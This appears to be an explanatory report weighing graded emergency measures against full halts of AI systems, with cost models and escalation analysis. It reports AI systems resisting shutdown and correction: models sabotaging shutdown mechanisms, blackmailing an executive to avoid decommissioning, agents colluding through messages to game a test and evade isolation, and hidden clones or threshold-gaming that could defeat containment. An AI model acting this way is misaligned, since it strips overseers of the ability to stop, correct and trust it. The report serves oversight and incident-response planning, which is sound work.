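Two other incidents resembled graded measures, though neither was deliberate. On July 21, people could not log in for about half an hour in total, but OpenAI reports that those already signed in to ChatGPT could keep using it. The fault did not directly affect the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. On July 30, a shortage of computing capacity caused some ChatGPT conversations to fail for almost an hour and a half, while OpenAI kept the public API running normally. Both incidents disrupted fewer kinds of work than a full halt would have, but OpenAI did not report how many people they affected or how much work people lost.

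### When substitutes fail together

A customer's backup may fail at the same time as the main service. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all had problems at overlapping times on September 3, 2026. Claude slowed sharply for almost three hours, and ChatGPT was slow and unstable for more than two. Both were impaired for about an hour and a half, so a customer could not have avoided the problem during that time by switching from one to the other.

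The Slovenian magazine remarked that the world had, surprisingly, not stopped. This is an impression, and the available counts don't test it. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States, but most people who lose a service never file a complaint, and a complaint doesn't show what the person was trying to do.

Ordinary office software can fail too. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* describes disruptions to Claude of about two hours and two and a half hours on November 13, 2026, during a global Microsoft 365 outage. An office that planned to replace its AI agents with staff sending emails might have lost both the agents and email.

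### How many firms depend on AI

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by Kent Applied, reports that 24.6% of businesses used AI in the US Census Bureau's survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates from the Bureau's data that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over six surveys.

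Other surveys give much higher figures because their questions and samples of firms differ. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

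Adoption rates alone overstate how much firms depend on AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of firms that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs business program. Of those using AI, only 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The rest could probably cope with a short halt more easily.

Agents are a better indicator of dependence, because they do work that staff may no longer do. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which about 20% of organizations, and 40% of those with more than $1 billion in revenue, were expanding agents across the business. Small firms may still be more exposed in one respect. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, says small firms are more likely to depend on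 the same few models, while large firms can afford a wider range.

Many firms also lack the means to choose a less disruptive measure, since a firm that can't stop one agent may have to stop them all. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

### One company, five measures

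A hypothetical company trains its own AI model and sells 1,000 businesses access to it. Their agents work around the clock, and each business gets $50 worth of work an hour from the service. The company also runs 100 research jobs on its training computers. These numbers and all the inputs in the table, including the 24-hour duration, are assumed. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Measure | Affected (N, assumed) | Hourly loss for each (D, assumed) | Share replaced (S, assumed) | Restart cost (R, assumed) | Cost of 24 hours |
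|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked payment access | 300 customers | $10 | 50% | $30,000 | $66,000 |
| Training pause | 100 research jobs | $100 | 50% | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Rollback | 1,000 customers | $5 | 0% | $50,000 | $170,000 |
| Throttle to half speed | 1,000 customers | $25 | 20% | $10,000 | $490,000 |
| Full halt, customers' share | 1,000 customers | $50 | 40% | $100,000 | $820,000 |
| Full halt, research share | 100 research jobs | $100 | 0% | $20,000 | $260,000 |

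The full halt costs $1,080,000, about 16 times as much as revoking payment access. Revocation is cheap here because only 300 customers let their agents pay for things, and staff can make half of those payments by hand.

During the training pause, the company can use some of the idle chips for other work, which it could not do under a full halt. The pause does not disrupt customers at first. The rollback causes little disruption per hour because the older model can still do 90% of the work.

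The throttle figure depends heavily on the assumption that half the speed means half the value. An agent that prepares reports overnight may still finish by morning, so its owner would lose nothing. An agent that answers phone calls may become useless if callers have to wait twice as long for each reply. If throttling made every customer's agent useless, the hourly loss would be the full $50, and throttling would cost customers almost as much as a halt, or even more, because fewer of them would have arranged a substitute.

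### When a milder measure costs more

The order in the table depends on every measure lasting 24 hours. The throttle costs customers $20,000 for each hour it continues, so after about 54 hours it has cost more than the one-day halt. A week of throttling costs $3.37 million, three times as much as the halt.

Other measures take longer to cost more than the halt; the rollback takes about eight and a half days. A two-week training pause, the same length as the one OpenAI disclosed in August, would cost this imaginary company $1.7 million.

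A throttle may last a long time because it puts less pressure on the operator to finish the repair than a halt does. Customers complain less about a slow service than about an outage, and engineers may move on to other problems. But if the repair takes a week under either measure, the halt causes more disruption, so a halt is less disruptive overall only if it ends sooner.

The calculation also counts delayed work as lost work. If customers catch up afterward, as the Ethereum developers partly seem to have done, a short halt causes less disruption than calculated. Catching up is harder after a long throttle, because customers need spare capacity to clear the backlog and the throttle has been using it up for days.

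### When customers move to another provider

Suppose customers replace 80% of their lost work during the one-day halt instead of 40%. Their loss before restart costs falls from $720,000 to $240,000. This reduction is a real improvement if they do the extra work by hand or on a safer system.

But customers may do this by moving to a provider with weaker safeguards. If 50 of the 80 percentage points move to that provider, it takes on $600,000 worth of work a day. The formula then gives a lower cost for the halt, even though a criminal among the customers may find it easier to get help with an attack.

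The Italian ban had a similar side effect. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose soon after it began. People who got around the ban kept their access to ChatGPT, so the ban disrupted them less but also did less to protect their data.

An operator should therefore estimate separately how much work customers will do by hand, how much they will move to a safer system and how much to a riskier one. Moving work to a riskier system reduces the cost C, but it also reduces L, the loss the measure would avert. An operator who considered only C would rate a halt more highly the easier it was to evade.

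### Measures without measurements

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what customers lose when an operator throttles a model, revokes its agents' payment access or rolls it back for safety reasons. OpenAI did not give a total cost for its training pauses.

The long, deliberate suspension of Fable 5 would be a good case to study, but there seems to be no public estimate of its cost. Wu's analysis covers only outages of up to 24 hours. Multiplying the cost of a short outage by the number of days wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because people usually wait for an outage to end but may cancel projects or change providers permanently if a government orders a halt with no end date.

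Companies could measure the disruption from milder measures themselves. An operator could throttle a randomly chosen 1% of willing customers for a few hours and compare their completed work with everyone else's during the test and over the following week. The same method would work for a rollback. A long full halt is much harder to test this way, because few customers would volunteer to lose their AI service for two weeks.

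## Acting in steps or halting at once

A graded measure usually causes less disruption than a full halt, but only if it works. If it fails, the operator has to halt the system anyway, and the disruption from the measure and the damage done in the meantime add to that of the halt. The choice therefore depends on how likely the milder measure is to fail and how much harm the delay would allow.

### The case for steps

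An operator can justify a mild restriction with weaker evidence than a halt requires, and early evidence is usually weak. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law provides for stopping dangerous machines, cites research in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Few managers would shut down a whole service over such a warning, but they might well pause one agent.

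In practice, most harmful AI systems may never be stopped. Perez had two language models classify reports from a public database of AI incidents, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 cases. In 632 of the cases a stop had been possible but absent, and 506 of those lacked legal authority. The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably leaves out many stops that prevented harm. Most of the cases also involved material such as deepfakes. Only about a tenth involved agents, and those usually lacked the technical means for a stop. Still, the result suggests that a measure a junior engineer has the authority to impose is worth having, even if a stronger one would work better.

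An abrupt halt can also cause harm. Perez compares three older technologies. Anyone can stop an escalator with a button, but a needless stop can injure the riders. Suddenly cutting off a chemical process can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut the plant down in a set order. Stopping one train affects others on the network. If agents control physical equipment, the operator may have to act in steps. The EU AI Act requires that certain high-risk systems can be halted "in a safe state", but it doesn't define that state.

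Operators can learn more about a problem while the system is still running. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes avoid alerting an intruder so that they can learn the intruder's identity and goals and find out how to keep the intruder out. An operator could similarly watch which servers a restricted agent tries to contact. This makes sense only while the agent can do little damage.

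Finally, an operator can more easily undo a partial measure that resulted from a mistake or a trick. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If the stranger had been able only to pause the agent, the owner could have restarted it.

### The case for a decisive halt

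The argument for speed is that a dangerous system may spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes shutdown as fairly simple while the AI runs only in data centers, but possibly infeasible once it has spread widely to personal computers. The paper lists switching off parts of the electrical grid as an option for further research. Gruetzemacher uses "self-exfiltration window" for the short period before such spread, when a capable system has escaped its operator's control but still depends on computers that people can identify. An operator who spends two days on a measure that fails may miss this window.

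*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a much larger halt, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI until researchers have justified confidence that they can continue without catastrophe. That could take decades. Countries would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to impose the moratorium. The timescale of this industry-wide policy makes no sense for one company repairing a faulty release, but the worry about losing the chance to stop applies to both.

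A complete stop is also easier to check than a partial one. Barnett and colleagues suggest a moratorium on making new AI chips, partly because rival countries could easily verify it. Verifying how existing chips are used is harder. They consider the technology for restricting a whole data center ready to use, but say monitoring through software or special chip hardware has no working prototypes yet. In an emergency, a government might be able to confirm that a data center is off, but not that one still running is doing only harmless work.

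An adversary may also learn from each partial measure. A human attacker whose account is blocked can work out what triggered the block. Research cited by Perez shows that a system trained by reinforcement learning can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid them. The danger is smaller with a deployed model, because its weights no longer change and a new instance has no memory of what happened to earlier ones. But instances can share what they learn if they have a common memory or, as in the July incident at OpenAI, a message board.

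Partial success may also weaken the will to go further. If a throttle removes 90% of the visible damage, customers and managers have much less reason to accept a halt to remove the rest. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained AI would probably keep quiet, which would make it tempting to lift the restrictions. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often partial success has this effect in AI incidents. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, predict that managers who have only a drastic option will delay using it. Both could be right, since having a mild measure available may make managers more likely to respond at first but less likely to escalate later. One remedy is to halt the system automatically after a deadline unless someone has shown that the mild measure worked.

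O'Brien and colleagues don't treat acting in steps as a reason to wait for certainty. In their Model D scenario, the strange replies have been going on for about four hours by 5 a.m., and the security team has analyzed them but still doesn't know the cause. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader orders an emergency shutdown without further permission. The leader does this partly because the cause is unknown, and also because of the scale of the problem and the level of risk.

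### A decision model

A simple calculation can show when it is worth trying a graded measure first. It uses these quantities:

- H is the daily cost of a full halt.
- h is the daily cost of the graded measure.
- T is the number of days the repair takes.
- p is the probability that the graded measure fails.
- d is the number of days before the operator replaces a failed measure with a full halt.
- L is the added loss caused by that delay.

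Halting at once costs HT. If the operator tries the graded measure first, it costs hT when it works. When it fails, the operator pays for d days of the measure, a full halt of T days and the added loss. The expected cost is

(1 − p)hT + p(hd + HT + L)

This is less than HT when

(1 − p)(H − h)T > p(hd + L)

The left side is the saving if the measure works, multiplied by the chance that it does. The right side is the extra cost if it fails, multiplied by the chance of failure.

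Suppose that, in thousands of dollars, H is 100, h is 10 and L is 5,000, with a repair time of 10 days and a delay of 2 days. The measure saves 900 if it works and costs an extra 5,020 if it fails. The two sides are equal when

p = 900 / (900 + 5,020) ≈ 0.15

The operator should therefore try the graded measure only if it has at least an 85% chance of working.

A false alarm counts as a success for the graded measure, because there is nothing to contain. If the emergency has a 30% chance of being real, and the measure would fail against 40% of real ones, p is 12% (0.3 × 0.4) and the operator should start with the graded measure. If new evidence doubles the chance that the emergency is real to 60%, p rises to 24% and a halt is better.

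The loss L also depends on the delay. In the table, the damage either grows by 2,500 a day or doubles every day, with the starting rate set so that both cases reach 5,000 after two days.

| Delay before the halt | L with steady damage | Break-even p | L with damage doubling daily | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,500 | 26% | 1,667 | 35% |
| 2 days | 5,000 | 15% | 5,000 | 15% |
| 4 days | 10,000 | 8% | 25,000 | 3.5% |
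| 7 days | 17,500 | 5% | 211,667 | 0.4% |

An operator who can tell within six hours whether a measure is working could accept a failure rate of 59% if damage is steady, and a higher rate if damage keeps doubling, because little harm occurs at the start. An operator who tries three measures in turn for two days each lets the damage double for six days, by which time L has reached 105,000. If harm grows that fast, escalating one measure at a time is a mistake.

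The two camps disagree largely about L. If L is 100, because a chatbot is giving bad advice on spreadsheets, steps are worthwhile even with an 88% chance of failure. If L is a million, the break-even chance of failure falls below one in 1,000. People who think a failed measure could lead to human extinction will accept almost no chance of failure, and better estimates of h or T won't change their minds.

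### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a full halt always works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that switching off the original system may not stop a wider process, because other people and systems may already have acted on its outputs. If an immediate halt would have prevented only half of the 5,000, the added loss from delay is 2,500 and the break-even rises to 26%. A less effective halt therefore strengthens the case for trying a milder measure first.

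The model also assumes that a successful graded measure lets no harm through, and that the repair takes equally long either way. Both assumptions favor acting in steps, but the model leaves out what investigators learn from a system that is still running, which might shorten the repair.

Treating p as fixed is a problem if the opponent adapts, since each restriction may make the next one more likely to fail. Averaging also treats a small chance of disaster as equal to a certain, moderate loss. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost 5,000, or an operator whose failure could kill people, should want a much lower p than the formula gives.

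There have been too few AI incidents to estimate p reliably. An operator can still use the formula to work out how confident they would need to be to justify waiting.

### Accidents and adversaries

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that can be reset, and for adversaries, deliberate measures that stay in place until verification. If a breaker is damaged or compromised, the systems should stay disconnected.

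In the model, a circuit breaker gives a low p in an accident, but an adversary makes p high and can start again after an early reset. There is some agreement on the point about accidents. Barnett and colleagues, who favor the capacity for a coordinated halt, also recommend circuit breakers against cascading failures in stock markets, power grids and supply chains.

The two are hard to tell apart in the first hours. Gruetzemacher admits that doing so is very important and that the framework doesn't explain how. For example, in one of the framework's categories, "emergent autonomous dynamics", many AI systems embedded in infrastructure together produce what looks like hostile action, although none has a hostile strategy.

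The attack on Hugging Face was just as hard to classify. Perez points out that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI's first account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. According to later reports, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, not to escape human control, but they got around barriers as an adversary would.

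How the agents respond to restrictions is therefore a better early guide than their motive. If the operator cuts one route and the activity returns by another, the operator should treat the incident as adversarial, whatever the agents were trying to achieve. If the activity stops, the incident may have been an accident, but an adversary could also be waiting.

The known record suggests that accidents are far more common than systems resisting being stopped. Perez found only two cases of such resistance among the 1,213 incidents. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither resembles a plot to take control. In laboratory tests, however, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to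 finish a task. Perez cautions that such experiments show the behavior is possible, not that it is common. In a test built from realistic, harmless situations, models resisted about 16% of the time. The incident record is also limited because it includes few agents as capable as those of 2026.

Mistaking an adversary for an accident can do much more harm than the reverse, even if adversaries are rare. In the worked example, keeping the graded measure for another day causes a loss of 10, and lifting it too early could cause a loss of 5,000. If one more day would show whether there is an adversary, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 0.2%. An extra day of a full halt causes a loss of 100, so the chance has to be above 2%.

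A reasonable default is to let a breaker trip automatically but require a person to find the cause before resetting it. This would be too slow for a hospital system that nurses need back within minutes. There, the operator could allow one automatic reset and require a manual one if the breaker trips again. Power companies use similar switches, called reclosers, which automatically restore a line after a fault but leave it disconnected after a few failed attempts.

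### Whether an AI system can receive a signal

The idea of an escalation ladder comes from nuclear strategy. In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn described 44 rungs from a political crisis to all-out nuclear war. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from coercion, which works only if the opponent decides to give in. A limited attack can coerce by warning that worse will follow. For this to work, the opponent has to understand the warning, believe it and expect to be spared if it complies.

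Most graded measures work by directly restricting what an AI system can do. Disconnecting a server, for example, stops its traffic whatever the model believes about the operator's resolve. Gruetzemacher therefore says that the ladder of measures for AI incidents is less about signaling than about keeping measures proportionate and deciding who may authorize them. But Gruetzemacher also argues that credible containment plans could deter an AI system from trying to take control, by making it less sure of success.

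Deterrence of this kind would work only on a system that has goals lasting beyond one task, knows about the plans, and prefers what happens if it behaves. Many AI systems may not meet all three conditions. A system that starts each conversation afresh won't know about an earlier restriction unless its memory or training data includes it. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon may have little to lose, and Gruetzemacher concedes that such a system might take significant risks.

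An AI system's preferences could also be unlike those of any government. Perez discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer to build systems whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak system could not reach that goal and would do useful work instead, while one strong enough to defeat its containment would shut itself down. Threatening such a system with shutdown would encourage it to misbehave.

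The limited experimental evidence suggests that threats can backfire. In a study by Anthropic that Perez describes, leading models in a simulated company learned that they were about to be decommissioned, and they blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. The situation was artificial, and it tested a threat of replacement, not an offer to spare a model that behaved well. The result is still a good reason not to tell a suspect system what the next step will be.

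If a developer publishes the exact triggers for each level of emergency measures, a model that has read them could stay just below the threshold. Staff and customers need to know what each level means for them, but they don't always need the exact thresholds. Emergency measures do make sense as signals when the signals are meant for people. A criminal who sees a developer close accounts quickly may give up, and a company that halts its own model may persuade a competitor to check for the same fault.

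### Starting broadly and relaxing later

An operator can begin with a broad restriction, rather than the mildest measure, and relax it as evidence arrives. The "Last-minute Wake-up" plan of Barnett and colleagues follows this approach. It assumes that governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. They would first deal with the emergency, then control computing worldwide, either by shutting chips off completely or by allowing some work once someone can verify it.

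The suspension of Fable 5 ended in stages that followed a similar order. Perez points out that existing laws on stopping AI contain almost no provisions for this kind of gradual return based on evidence.

The worked example shows why this order can be attractive. Suppose the operator halts everything for one day and uses the time to test whether a narrow measure would be enough. The operator then switches to the narrow measure for the other nine days if it would be enough, and otherwise continues the halt.

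| First response | Cost if the narrow measure is enough | Cost if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure | 100 | 6,020 |
| Full halt throughout | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One-day halt, then the narrow measure if it passes the test | 190 | 1,000 |

If the test is perfect, the one-day halt has a lower expected cost than starting with the narrow measure whenever p is above about 1.8%. If the test misses half of the cases in which the narrow measure would fail, the average cost of those cases rises from 1,000 to 3,560. The one-day halt then has the lowest expected cost only when p is between about 3.5% and 24%. Above about 24%, the operator should keep the full halt.

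Investigators may not learn much from a day when no instances are running. They can learn more if the broad restriction covers every agent's tools and outside connections but leaves the instances running under observation. This fits Gruetzemacher's idea of containment, in which a system may survive as long as it can't operate freely. The restriction is unsafe if the agents control equipment that depends on them.

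Starting with a broad restriction also means that someone has to show each relaxation is safe, whereas acting in steps means that someone has to argue for each stronger measure while customers complain about the last one. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring a model with a demonstrated ability to cause a catastrophe. They also advise developers to write exceptions into contracts that guarantee a minimum amount of service, because these guarantees could otherwise push a company to restore a dangerous model.

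The dormant clones that Gruetzemacher warns about could defeat a gradual return too, if a hidden program monitors the news for reports that people are lifting the restrictions and then restarts the AI. Restoring a small part first, without announcing it, would make this harder. The surest protection would be to leave some restrictions in place permanently or replace the affected hardware, but Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

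Broad restrictions are a poor routine response to weak alarms. In the example, each false alarm costs 90 more when the operator starts with a broad restriction instead of the narrow measure. Fifty false alarms a year would cost an extra 4,500, almost as much as the loss of 5,000 that the policy is meant to prevent.
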